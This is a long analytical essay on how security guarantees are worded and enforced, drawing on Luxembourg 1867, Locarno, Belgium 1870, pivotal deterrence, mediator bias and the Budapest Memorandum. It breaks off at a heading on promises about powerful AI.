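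Derby's best evidence, in the July debate in Hansard, came from two treaties of 1856. Seven powers had guaranteed the Ottoman Empire "in common". Fifteen days later, three of them guaranteed it again "jointly and severally", which would have been pointless if the earlier treaty already bound each of them individually. But Derby also read out the conference record, in which Prussia's envoy asked for the same guarantee that Belgium had, and Derby himself held that Belgium's guarantee bound each power individually. Prussia may therefore have thought it was getting a stronger guarantee than Britain was giving.

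The vague clause was still useful in 1867 because it got France and Prussia to sign. Stanley was certain that without it the conference would have collapsed and the two would have gone to war. But it gave Luxembourg little protection later. When Germany occupied Luxembourg on 2 August 1914, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, referred the French ambassador to Derby's interpretation. On 4 August Britain went to war over Belgium. Britain had guaranteed both countries and Germany violated both guarantees that week, but Belgium mattered more to British security, so we can't attribute Britain's different responses to the wording alone.

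The wording of a guarantee could change how likely the guarantors are to act. Suppose one of five guarantors commits the violation, and each of the other four is independently 80 percent likely to be willing to act. If all four must agree, they act 41 percent of the time. If any three can decide for the group, they act 82 percent of the time. If each must act on its own, at least one does so 99.8 percent of the time. On Derby's interpretation, the guarantors would never be obliged to act in this case, because the violator's own breach releases everyone.

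The 99.8 percent figure is too optimistic because guarantors often stay out for the same reasons, a single one may be too weak to help, and each may wait for another to take on the burden. Derby described the great powers' 1831 promise to Belgium as binding each of them separately, yet when Belgium asked for enforcement in 1832, only Britain and France used force. A clause that excludes the accused party and lets a majority act for the rest avoids the worst result of 1867 without relying on one state to do everything.

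### A promise that never began: France in 1919

After the First World War, Marshal Ferdinand Foch wanted France to hold the Rhine permanently. He warned that British or American help could not arrive in time to save France. Prime Minister Georges Clemenceau gave up the demand in return for two treaties, signed on 28 June 1919, in which Britain and the United States each promised to come to France's aid immediately if Germany attacked without provocation.

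Britain's treaty would take effect only when the United States ratified its own. Parliament approved the British treaty in July, but the US Senate never approved the American one, so France lost both guarantees. Neither government had broken a promise that was in force. Britain gave France no replacement until the Locarno treaties of 1925.

Britain had good reason to avoid facing Germany without the United States. But the arrangement was weak for France because its concession did not depend on the US Senate's vote. Clemenceau had obtained a clause letting the Allies prolong their occupation of the Rhineland if the guarantees against Germany proved insufficient, but the occupying troops left in 1930, five years ahead of schedule. A party that agrees to give up a means of defence in exchange for a guarantee should keep it until the guarantee is in force.

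The 1919 treaties would have lapsed when the Council of the League of Nations agreed, by majority vote if necessary, that the League itself gave France enough protection. That end point was clear because everyone could have checked the date of the vote. A promise that lapses when "circumstances change" lets a reluctant guarantor claim during a crisis that the promise has already expired.

### Abandonment and entrapment

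Firm wording makes a guarantor more likely to act, even when the protected party started the fight. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), Glenn Snyder described a trade-off between the risks of abandonment, in which an ally fails to help, and entrapment, in which an ally drags its partner into a war the partner would rather avoid. A loose promise makes the protected party fear abandonment, while a firm one makes the guarantor fear entrapment.

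In *Constructing International Security* (2012), Benson attributes the danger of firm promises to moral hazard, the tendency of a protected party to take risks it would not take without protection. He counts 259 alliances between 1816 and 2000 that aimed to deter threats to a member. Of these, 74 promised help unconditionally, 139 promised it only if an outsider started the conflict, and 46 were ambiguous about whether help would come.

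*Unpacking Alliances* compared how often states holding such promises became targets. If a state had a conditional promise, the estimated chance that another state would start a militarised dispute with it in a given year fell by 18 percent, from 0.63 to 0.52 percent. For a minor power with a conditional promise from a major one, the chance of a violent dispute fell by 39 percent. States with unconditional promises were 25 percent more likely to become targets. Ambiguous promises had no clear overall effect, although minor powers that held them faced fewer nonviolent challenges.

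These figures do not prove that conditions prevent attacks. Benson suggests that leaders may give unconditional promises when they already expect war, which would make the promises look dangerous even if they helped. Adversaries may also strike early at a state whose allies would support it if it attacked pre-emptively.

In *Ally provocateur*, Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013) looked at whether protected states themselves start more disputes. They focused on revisionist states, those that had publicly demanded a change in territory, policy or government. Each case was one state's relations with one possible target in one year. Revisionist states with an unconditional promise started disputes in 109 of 159 cases (69 percent), compared with 1,505 of 3,067 (49 percent) for those without one.

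After controlling for other influences, the paper gives probabilities of 32.5 percent with an unconditional promise, 32.2 percent with a conditional one and 32.1 percent with no alliance. But it calculates these figures by adding separate marginal effects, which is not valid in its logit model. Applying the paper's coefficients to the same 32.1 percent baseline gives about 47 percent with an unconditional promise and 35 percent with a conditional one. So the results support the moral hazard argument better than the published probabilities suggest. The evidence is still limited. Only 159 cases combine revisionism with an unconditional promise, and states may announce demands because a dispute is already under way.

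Entrapment also seems to be rare for the United States. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports only five apparent cases in 65 years of American conflicts, during which the country had more than 60 formal allies. This may mean governments exaggerate the danger, or that they control it by writing escape clauses and choosing their allies carefully.

A guarantor may benefit from some moral hazard. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, argue that an ally's aggressiveness can strengthen deterrence, since an adversary has less to gain by challenging a state that will resist harder. But moral hazard is a problem for the guarantor of a mutual agreement, who wants to restrain both sides.

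### When ambiguity restrains both sides

In 1954, Communist China began shelling Quemoy, an island just off its coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan controlled. The United States wanted to deter an invasion without letting the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, start a war that Americans would have to fight. The US treaty with Chiang covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores, and other territories only by mutual agreement. Secretary of State Dulles called the approach "deterrence by uncertainty".

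Benson notes that the United States would have found it hard to monitor fighting around the small islands or to tell who had started it. A promise to help "if attacked" would therefore have given Chiang a reason to provoke an attack. Suppose China gains 2 by attacking if the United States stays out and loses 3 if it intervenes, while Chiang gains 2 by starting a fight if the United States helps him and loses 3 if it doesn't. China is deterred if the chance that the United States will intervene is at least 40 percent, and Chiang is restrained if it is at most 60 percent. If both believe the United States has a 50 percent chance of keeping its promise, neither has a reason to start a fight.

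If Chiang would lose only 1 by fighting alone, he holds back only if the chance of American help is at most a third. No single probability of help then deters both sides, but a conditional promise does if the United States helps only when it believes China started the fight, and is right at least two times in three. A guarantor can therefore do better with a conditional promise even if its information is far from perfect. Benson (2013), in *Errata*, hypothesizes that when the guarantor's information is too poor for that, ambiguous or unconditional promises will be more common than conditional ones.

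The results at Quemoy were mixed. Communist forces captured another offshore island, Yijiangshan, in January 1955, and the Nationalists evacuated the Dachen Islands the next month. But the Nationalists kept Quemoy, and neither side invaded the other's main territory. Thomas Schelling thought the visible loophole had weakened the American threat. In Benson's theory, such a loophole can still be worthwhile because it also restrains the ally.

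This defence of ambiguity works only if the protected party might provoke a fight and the adversary believes that the guarantor might intervene. Luxembourg was too weak to provoke France or Prussia, so Britain had no need to restrain it, and the vague promise mainly left Britain free to choose whether to act. Parties can check for this kind of evasion by asking a guarantor what it would do after an open and unprovoked attack. A guarantor that is using ambiguity to restrain its ally should be able to name a case in which it would act and show that it has prepared to do so.

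Political assurances such as the Budapest Memorandum can hide unwillingness in the same way.

### A test for any clause

Before signing, the parties can check whether an outsider with poor information could tell when each clause had been triggered. An outsider could tell that "foreign troops have crossed Belgium's border", but could not identify "unprovoked aggression" if both sides had a plausible story about who started the fighting. An outsider should also be able to tell when the guarantee has ended, which the 1919 treaties made possible by requiring a recorded vote.

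A guarantee that passes this test can still fail if the guarantor is unwilling to act, as in 1967, when nobody doubted that Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran. Passing does make it harder for an unwilling guarantor to blame unclear evidence for not acting.

When a violation is hidden, the drafter can tie the trigger to something visible. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a data centre has broken a ban on "training more capable models", but can tell whether the operator admitted inspectors within 48 hours of a request. Because honest states sometimes refuse inspections too, the clause could impose a small penalty for refusal, such as a temporary halt to chip deliveries, and reserve severe punishment for a confirmed breach.

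## Guaranteeing two rivals against each other

In August 1870, with France and Prussia at war, Britain promised each of them that it would help defend Belgium if the other invaded. A guarantor in this position promises to join the victim of whichever rival cheats first. Joining the victim punishes the cheat and makes up some of the victim's loss, and it is easier for the guarantor than punishing the cheat alone, because the victim fights too.

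### How much weight the outsider needs

Suppose that A has a strength of 100 and B has 80, that whoever cheats first gains 30, and that the stronger side wins.

| | Cheat | Victim alone | Victim with an outsider of 30 | Victim with an outsider of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A cheats first** | 130 | 80 | 110 | 140 |
| **B cheats first** | 110 | 100 | 130 | 160 |

Without an outsider, either rival wins by cheating first. With an outsider of strength 60, whichever rival cheats first loses. An outsider of strength 30 restrains only B, so B can no longer gain by cheating first but has no protection from A. To restrain both, the outsider needs a strength of more than 50, the gap between A's strength after cheating and B's. Few outsiders would be strong enough to restrain both the United States and China.

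Both rivals must also believe that the outsider could join either side. Suppose a rival that cheats gets 5 if the outsider stays out and 0 if it joins the victim, while each rival gets 3 if both comply. A rival then complies if it thinks the outsider is at least 40 percent likely to act against it. If B puts that chance at 90 percent but A, an old friend of the outsider, puts it at 20 percent, A expects 4 from cheating rather than 3 from complying. B can work this out, so it has little reason to rely on the agreement, even though the threat against B is believable.

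Mistakes about who cheated first are especially harmful here. If B cheats and persuades the outsider that A did it, A, with a strength of 100, faces a combined strength of 170.

### Pivotal deterrence

The political scientist Timothy Crawford developed a theory of this role in *Pivotal Deterrence* (2003). He calls the outsider a pivot because it tries to deter two adversaries from attacking each other by threatening to change its alignment. Knopf (2006), in *Book Review by Jeffrey W. Knopf of Pivotal Deterrence*, notes that this goes against the usual advice that a state must clearly take a side to influence a dispute.

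The pivot can make two threats. If A would start a war only with the pivot's help, the pivot can hold A back by threatening to stay neutral. If A would attack as long as the pivot stayed out, the pivot has to threaten to help B. But B may take that threat as permission to start a war itself. Crawford's answer is ambiguity, which leaves both rivals unsure what the pivot will do.

In a two-sided guarantee, the guarantor deals with the same difficulty by promising to help B only if A moves first, so B cannot treat the threat against A as permission. This works if the guarantor can tell who moved first. If it can't, ambiguity may be the better choice, as it was for the United States at Quemoy.

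Pivotal deterrence requires that the rivals fear each other more than the pivot, and that the pivot be strong enough to affect the outcome of a war. A review that shares the book's title, *Pivotal Deterrence* (2004), lists stricter conditions. The pivot must be at least as powerful as the rivals, prefer the status quo, and believe that both rivals want to change it and would go to war if assured of the pivot's support. In the example, the outsider with a strength of 60 was weaker than either rival but could still affect the outcome, so equal power is not always necessary when the rivals are closely matched.

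Crawford thinks success depends mainly on whether the rivals have anyone else to turn to. Two of his cases are successes. In the 1870s the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, kept Austria and Russia from going to war. When Russia asked in 1876 whether Germany would stay out of such a war, he replied that Germany could not let either country lose its place as a great power. In the 1960s the United States restrained Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. President Johnson warned Turkey in 1964 that its NATO allies might not defend it if invading the island brought in the Soviet Union, and Turkey did not invade.

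Britain failed to prevent war in 1914, when France already had Russia as an ally and Germany had Austria-Hungary. Many historians have blamed Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, for not committing Britain firmly to France. Crawford interprets Grey's vagueness as an attempt to restrain both sides, and Knopf accepts that it had some effect in the last days of the crisis.

Crawford also describes a "blame game", in which each rival tries to get the other to escalate first, hoping that the pivot will then stay out or turn against the one that escalated. A guarantee that depends on who cheats first gives rivals the same incentive. Knopf's main criticism is that the theory explains success almost entirely by the distribution of power and the available allies, so it gives a leader little guidance once a crisis has begun.

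### Belgium in 1870

Prussia was one of the guarantors of Belgium's neutrality under the 1839 treaty, but on 25 July 1870 *The Times* published an old draft treaty under which Prussia would have helped France take Belgium. France and Prussia had both promised to respect Belgium in their new war. But William Gladstone, the prime minister, told the House of Commons (in Hansard) that each considered itself released if the other violated Belgian neutrality. Either might therefore have invaded because it expected the other to.

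On 30 July Britain offered both governments identical agreements. France wanted to change the wording, but Gladstone thought that changing it for one side could wreck the arrangement, so he sent Paris an explanation instead. Prussia signed on 9 August and France signed two days later. The London Gazette printed the Prussian text as *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia*.

Under each treaty, Britain would use its army and navy alongside the other signatory if that signatory's enemy violated Belgium's neutrality. Britain did not have to join the war beyond Belgium's borders. As printed in The London Gazette, the treaties lasted until twelve months after peace, when Belgium's neutrality would again depend on the 1839 guarantee alone.

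The treaties avoided the weakness that Lord Derby had pointed out in the Luxembourg guarantee, where the likely violators were also the guarantors. Britain now had a separate agreement with each likely violator about what to do if the other broke its word. Gladstone argued mainly, according to Hansard, that the 1839 treaty would have required Britain to act without being sure of help, while the new treaties secured a powerful partner in advance. In the earlier decision rule, the new treaties lowered K, the guarantor's cost of acting.

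In Parliament, Benjamin Disraeli, the opposition leader, doubted that Britain could fight beside one army in Belgium and stay out of the rest of the war. Ralph Osborne asked what would happen if both belligerents invaded Belgium. Gladstone could only answer that Britain relied on their good faith, and that the danger of their combining had been greater before they signed. A two-sided guarantee does not protect against collusion. If the rivals in the table joined forces, they would have 180 against the outsider's 60.

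Both armies stayed out of Belgium. In early September the Prussians and their allies trapped a French army at Sedan, a few miles from the border. Some French soldiers escaped into Belgium, where the authorities disarmed and interned them.

It is hard to say how much of this the treaties achieved. Prussia had won important battles on the direct route into France before it signed, so it had little need to go through Belgium. Each side had said it would stay out of Belgium if the other did, which makes the situation closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma. Much of what the rivals needed was therefore reassurance, which two short treaties with an obvious trigger could provide. As Prussia kept winning, Britain's small army would have been less likely to change the outcome of the war, so the guarantee might have failed if Prussia had later wanted to enter Belgium.

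### Locarno and the Rhineland

In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Germany, France and Belgium promised not to attack one another, and Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium. The guarantee also covered the Treaty of Versailles' ban on German troops and fortifications in the Rhineland, which applied to German territory west of the Rhine and a 50-kilometre strip to the east. France wanted protection from Germany, and Germany had reason to want protection too, since French and Belgian troops had occupied the Ruhr, its industrial heartland, in 1923.

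The signatories of the *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* (1925, U.S. State Department text) gave the guarantee "collectively and severally", so none could claim, as Derby had, that it was bound only if all the others acted. A party that suspected a violation had to take the matter to the Council of the League of Nations. If the Council found a violation, each guarantor had to aid the victim immediately.

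This could take weeks, so the treaty had a faster procedure for a "flagrant" violation. A guarantor had to help at once, without waiting for the Council, if it was satisfied that the violation was an unprovoked act of aggression and that immediate action was necessary because troops had crossed the border, fighting had begun or armed forces had assembled in the demilitarised zone. The Council would still consider the case, and the signatories promised to follow its recommendations if all the members not already fighting agreed.

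The two procedures suited different violations. If Germany had quietly built a fort in the zone, the Council could have examined the evidence while France was still safe. If a German army had gathered there to invade, France might have lost the war by waiting for the Council. But each guarantor decided for itself whether a violation was flagrant, so a reluctant one could always choose the slower procedure.

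On 7 March 1936, Germany declared that it no longer considered the pact binding and sent roughly 20,000 soldiers into the zone, most of whom stayed east of the Rhine. It argued that France had broken the pact first by allying with the Soviet Union in 1935, an example of the blame game that Crawford describes. Germany had room to argue this because the pact already contained exceptions for France. According to *Locarno 1925*, by historians at the British Foreign Office, the drafters changed the pact so that France could act against Germany if the League decided to respond to a German attack on Poland or Czechoslovakia.

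Everyone could see the troops, but Britain did not treat their arrival as a reason for immediate action. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, told Parliament that he saw no threat of hostilities and that Britain would help France or Belgium if Germany attacked. On 19 March the Council found that Germany had violated the treaty. Under the slower procedure, that finding obliged the guarantors to help, but by then the troops had been in place for twelve days and removing them would have meant starting a war. Britain, Italy and France did not use force.

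The guarantors also had other reasons to stay out. Britain was supporting League sanctions against Italy, its fellow guarantor, which had invaded Ethiopia the previous year. Many people in Britain thought that Germany was only moving soldiers into its own territory. France, the main victim, did not act either, and a guarantor that has promised to join the victim can hardly go first. France had a caretaker government, and its generals did not want to act without a general mobilisation.

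Britain had also promised more than it had prepared to do. According to Military Wiki, a volunteer-written encyclopedia, the British chiefs of staff had privately told the government that Britain lacked the forces to back up the treaty. The promise to both sides made this harder to correct. If British officers had planned with the French how to fight Germany, Germany would have had good reason to think Britain had chosen a side. The officers would also have revealed British plans to a state that Britain might one day have to fight. Parallel talks with Germany about fighting France would have made matters worse, because each plan would have helped the country it was aimed against. Britain held staff talks with France and Belgium only in April 1936, after Germany had repudiated the treaty.

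The Belgian treaties of 1870 required less joint planning because two armies were already in the field and Britain would have joined one of them in a small area. The Locarno guarantors had to stay ready to fulfil their promise through years of peace. They were also trying to stop a government that wanted the Rhineland back whatever France did, so reassurance could not change its aim. A guarantor that can impose a penalty alone, such as an embargo, does not need to plan with one rival against the other.

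### Can a biased outsider be more believable?

Britain's difficulty with joint planning came from having to look impartial. In *Which Side Are You On*, Andrew Kydd (2003) argues that impartiality can also be a handicap for a mediator who provides information. In his model, A holds more of a disputed prize than it could expect to win in a war, but doesn't know whether its rival, B, is willing to fight for a larger share. The mediator has some information about B's resolve and can pass it on to A, who then decides how much to concede.

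If a mediator tells A that B is unlikely to fight, A will offer less and the risk of war will rise. A neutral mediator who only wants peace will therefore say that B is ready to fight, whether or not that is true. A knows this and ignores the warning, but it will believe the same warning from a mediator who shares its interests, because that mediator would tell A if A could safely offer less.

Kydd's example shows how strong this temptation is. A holds 60 percent of the prize and has a 40 percent chance of winning a war. A initially thinks there is an even chance that B would rather fight than accept the status quo, and the mediator's information is right 60 percent of the time. If the information suggests that B won't fight and the mediator reports this honestly, A offers B half of the prize, and war follows 20 percent of the time. If the mediator falsely reports that B will fight and A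 believes it, A offers about 58 percent, and the risk of war falls to about 3 percent.

β measures the mediator's bias. It is 0 for a mediator who doesn't care how the parties divide the prize and 1 for one who values A's share as much as A does. With these numbers, Kydd's formulas imply that the mediator is honest, whatever it learns, only if β is between about 0.78 and 1.38. Above that range, the mediator cares so much about A's share that it would hide evidence of B's resolve so that A wouldn't make a concession.

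Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, truthfully warned Argentina's military ruler that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig sympathised with Britain, and the Argentine leader did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin warned Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian president of Yugoslavia, that NATO might invade Kosovo. Russia sided with Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Months of bombing may explain that decision equally well, and Kydd acknowledges that another scholar disputes both Russia's loyalty to Milosevic and the importance of the invasion threat.

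Statistical studies of mediators disagree. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues found support for Kydd's argument in data on contentious issues from 1816 to 2001, but they also identified ways for unbiased mediators to become credible. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to become mediators. This selection makes simple comparisons of success rates unreliable. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, finds that a biased mediator, once accepted by the parties, can be as effective as an unbiased one.

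### Why punishing is different

Kydd deliberately leaves out rewards and threats, but part of the argument also applies to guarantors. A guarantor that would rather avoid the burden of punishing a cheater has a reason to report that nobody has cheated. A can therefore trust a report that B hasn't cheated more if it comes from A's friend, who would lose something if A were caught off guard. A friend may also be more willing to spend money or risk lives on A's behalf.

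A guarantor that favours A may not protect B when A cheats. Suppose the guarantor would lose 3 by reneging and 7 by acting, as in the earlier example of the neighbouring state. If it values protecting A from B at 8 and protecting B from A at 1, it acts for A (8 + 3 is more than 7) but not for B (1 + 3 is less than 7). A guarantor that valued each at 4 would be just willing to act for both, even though its total stake is smaller. One that cared about neither would not act at all, so choosing an indifferent guarantor does not solve the problem. Whether a guarantee protects both sides depends on the smaller of the guarantor's two stakes.

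*A Micro-Level Theory of UN Peacekeeping* makes a similar argument about local disputes. Members of the group that peacekeepers disfavour have less reason to settle peacefully, because they expect to be punished for violence but do not expect to be protected against the favoured group. The Cyprus guarantee had this defect, since two of its three guarantors each favoured a different community on the island.

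Kosovo shows how bias can cause trouble for a guarantor. In October 1998, under threat of NATO air strikes, Serbia accepted a deal negotiated by the American envoy Richard Holbrooke and withdrew some of its forces. The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an Albanian rebel group, moved into the areas they had left, and the fighting resumed. In *Pivotal Deterrence and the Kosovo War* (Brookings, 2001), Crawford argues that NATO also needed to deter the KLA, whatever crimes Serbian forces had committed, but failed to do so. NATO had threatened only Serbia, which left the KLA free to escalate. By contrast, Russia's bias towards Serbia may have made its warning a few months later more convincing.

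A patron can sometimes restrain its own side without fighting it. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's research on crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that challengers did worse when the mediator was their ally. An ally can threaten to withhold support, which is Crawford's milder threat and is usually easy to carry out. But this works only if the favoured side needs that support to win. If A can defeat B alone, B needs a guarantor that will act against A.

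A biased guarantor may still be good enough if only one side is tempted to cheat and the guarantor favours the other. If both are tempted, the parties can separate inspection from punishment. Each rival could choose a friendly state to inspect the other, while a guarantor with a substantial stake in protecting both decides on the punishment. The two inspectors will sometimes disagree, so the guarantor would need its own way of checking their reports.

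## Guarantees given in return for not building a weapon

A state that agrees not to build a dangerous weapon often wants protection in return. A stronger state can promise to help if someone attacks (a positive assurance) or promise not to attack (a negative assurance). Nuclear powers have given both to states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which almost every other country has agreed not to build nuclear weapons.

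A positive assurance may be as weak as a promise to raise an attack at the United Nations or as strong as a defence pact. Its giver must bear the burden of helping when help is needed. A negative assurance requires no sacrifice until its giver wants something it could take by force. In both cases, the weaker state may give up its weapon only once, while the stronger state has to keep its promise for decades.

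### Do guarantees stop states from seeking the bomb?

Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) combines statistics on many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It concludes that guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

*Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (Reiter, 2014) compares how alliances, foreign troops and foreign nuclear weapons stationed on a state's territory affect its motive to build a bomb. It found clear evidence that stationed nuclear weapons reduce that motive, very limited evidence that alliances do, and none that troops do. Fuhrmann and Sechser found that stationed nuclear weapons did not detectably improve an alliance's ability to prevent attacks. Both results could be right, because a weapon on an ally's soil may reassure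 the ally without changing the enemy's plans. But Reiter notes that a threatened state may refuse such weapons if it fears they will drag it into a war, so the states that accept them may already trust their protector more.

Other studies disagree about whether alliances with nuclear powers discourage states from seeking the bomb. According to *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang 2014), two found that a pact with a nuclear power made a state less likely to acquire the bomb but had no clear effect on whether it tried to. Two others found that states with such pacts were more likely to start a nuclear programme or acquire a weapon. The studies covered different countries and periods, and their margins of error were large.

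Comparing protected and unprotected states can also mislead if guarantors mostly protect threatened states. Suppose they protect 80 of 100 threatened states and 20 of 100 safe ones. Without protection, half of the threatened states and 5 percent of the safe ones would seek the bomb, and protection halves both rates. About 21 of the 100 protected states then seek it, compared with 14 of the 100 unprotected ones, so guarantees appear to cause proliferation even though they halve the rate in each group. Phillips's *Securing guarantees* examines how nuclear proliferation can strengthen a great power's commitments, so some guarantees may be a response to a nuclear programme.

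Narang thinks the design of an alliance explains some of the disagreement. He studied defence pacts from 1950 to 2001 and found that states with more precise and militarily integrated pacts spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue the bomb. Such pacts take more effort to negotiate and run, which may persuade the protected state that its guarantor is serious. Guarantors may also make that effort mainly for allies they already trust.

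The list of states that sought the bomb is open to dispute. Narang names South Korea and Taiwan among the allies that did not pursue it, but Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, includes both among the 12 of 27 American clients that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. With so few cases, reclassifying two could change a statistical result.

### Protection or pressure

South Korea began its weapons programme after President Nixon withdrew troops, and gave it up under American pressure in the mid-1970s. The guarantee alone did not stop the programme, though a data set might record the case as an ally under guarantee that never acquired the bomb.

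Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that West Germany held back from building a bomb between 1954 and 1969 because the United States threatened to withdraw its protection, while promising to maintain it if West Germany complied. That protection included a treaty, hundreds of thousands of troops and access to American nuclear weapons stored in West Germany. West Germany was still interested in a bomb because it could not be sure that the protection would last. This is hard to reconcile with Monteiro and Debs (2014), who argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state is willing to build the bomb only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers.

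It may seem odd that a threat of abandonment can reassure a state that fears abandonment. Suppose an ally values having both the bomb and protection at 8, protection alone at 6, the bomb alone at 3, and neither at 1. Let s be the chance that protection lasts if the ally complies, and t the chance that its protector leaves if it builds the bomb. Complying is worth 1 + 5s, and building is worth 8 − 5t, so the ally complies when

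s + t ≥ 1.4.

Even certain protection will not keep an ally from building the bomb if the ally expects no punishment for it. If the ally thinks protection is 90 percent likely to last, it complies only if it also thinks the guarantor is at least 50 percent likely to carry out its threat to leave. If it thinks protection is only 30 percent likely to last, no threat will work, because it expects to end up alone anyway.

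Miller finds Gerzhoy's case convincing but asks how much reassurance an ally needs. President Johnson's decision to drop plans for a shared NATO nuclear force seems to have revived West German interest in the bomb, even though American troops stayed. Miller also asks why allies start nuclear programmes if they can expect to be threatened. He suggests they did so because the United States had no reputation for enforcing nuclear restraint until the 1970s.

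Domestic politics is another possible explanation. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, about five weeks after Willy Brandt's new government took office. American threats may have kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons for years without determining when it formally renounced them.

### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. It held about 1,900 long-range warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles, more than 40 bombers and thousands of shorter-range weapons. Moscow controlled the launch codes, but Ukraine physically held the weapons. Ukraine sent the shorter-range weapons to Russia by May 1992.

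In January 1994, Ukraine agreed with Russia and the United States to give up the nuclear weapons still on its territory. Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, and the United States would help pay for dismantling the weapons. On 5 December, as Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three countries and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

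| What Russia, Britain and the United States promised | What happened |
|---|---|
| To respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more regions in 2022 |
| Not to threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the United Nations Charter | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022 |
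| Not to use economic coercion to gain advantages | Russia restricted Ukrainian imports in 2013 as Ukraine prepared to sign an agreement with the European Union |
| To seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine in the event of aggression, or a threat of aggression, in which nuclear weapons are used | No one has used nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto any such action |
| Not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it joined a nuclear-armed state in attacking them or their allies | None of the three has used them |
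| To consult if a question arose about these commitments | Russia refused to attend talks in March 2014 |

In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia promised Ukraine help against an attack only in the Security Council clause, which covered only nuclear aggression. Apart from the duty to consult, their other commitments were about what they would not do to Ukraine themselves.

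Ukraine had wanted a stronger commitment, but American officials chose the word "assurance" because "guarantee" would have suggested a military commitment like the one to NATO members, which Washington was unwilling to offer. They also wanted to avoid a treaty that would need Senate approval. Ukrainian and Russian use the same word for both ideas, so the American negotiators put on record that they meant it in the sense of the English "assurance". Ukrainian officials therefore knew about the distinction, even if much of the Ukrainian public did not.

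In late February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia took control of Crimea. On 5 March, American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, would not join them. Russia then vetoed a Security Council resolution on the crisis and annexed Crimea. President Vladimir Putin said that if a revolution had created a new state in Ukraine, Russia had signed no binding documents with it. Lavrov later claimed that Russia's only promise had been not to use nuclear weapons, ignoring the clauses on borders and force.

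The United States and its allies imposed sanctions, but Washington supplied no anti-tank missiles until 2018. Five days before the full-scale invasion of February 2022, President Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times to convene consultations under the memorandum and would now try a fourth time. After Russia invaded, the United States and Britain sent weapons and intelligence on a large scale but did not fight.

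Some people conclude that Ukraine should have kept its nuclear arsenal, as the political scientist John Mearsheimer urged in 1993. A working deterrent might have prevented Russia's invasions in 2014 and 2022. But Ukraine would first have had to replace Russia's controls on the weapons and maintain ageing warheads, while its economy was collapsing and both Russia and the United States opposed the effort. It might have faced sanctions, or an attack before the weapons were usable.

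Defenders of the memorandum say that Russia broke a negative assurance, but that Britain and the United States broke no promise because neither had given a positive guarantee to fight. Critics reply that Ukraine had good reason to expect a stronger response, and that the mild response in 2014 encouraged Russia to go further. The claim about encouragement is plausible but hard to test, since Russia might have invaded again anyway.

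As with Luxembourg in 1867, the most likely violator, Russia, was one of the powers making the promise, and it could also block the promised Security Council action. The exchange of warheads for fuel worked better because the parties could make it in stages and stop if the other side did not deliver. They could not do the same with protection from an invasion twenty years later. An agreement to pay for weapons and training every year would have been easier to check, though Ukraine might not have had the bargaining power to get one.

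### Allies reconsider the bargain

Several American allies are now debating whether American protection will last. *The U.S. Military Needs to Relearn Nuclear Signaling* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that American nuclear protection became less believable as the Trump administration openly reexamined its alliances. It says people in Japan, South Korea and Ukraine now treat acquiring nuclear weapons as a legitimate goal.

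South Korea's debate began earlier and, according to CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, reached the presidential level in 2023, when President Yoon Suk-yeol talked about the country's capacity to build the bomb. That April, in the Washington Declaration, the United States promised closer consultation on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. CSIS says the declaration tempered the debate, though people in Seoul and Tokyo still actively discuss the question.

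Allies may also look for substitutes. Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany’s new old nuclear dilemma* describes a German debate about nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain, as well as heavy investment in missile defence and conventional long-range weapons. A conventional missile that can hit important targets deep inside Russia gives Germany some deterrence without breaking its treaty obligations.

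A more emphatic American promise may not settle these doubts. The Stimson Center's *Fit for Purpose?* surveyed foreign policy elites in 24 allied countries, Israel and Taiwan in 2025, and found that allies fear entrapment as much as abandonment. An article by Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin, summarised in Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, found that polarisation among the American public undermines foreign trust whichever party holds the White House or Congress. If so, a change of president alone would not restore that trust.

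Public debate about nuclear weapons is still far from a weapons programme, and an ally that builds the bomb could lose its remaining protection. Dalton (2026) calls it wishful thinking that nuclear weapons would solve these states' security problems. But American threats to leave will do less to restrain an ally that already expects the United States to leave. In the example above, that expectation corresponds to a lower s, the chance that protection lasts if the ally complies.

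### Promising not to misuse powerful AI

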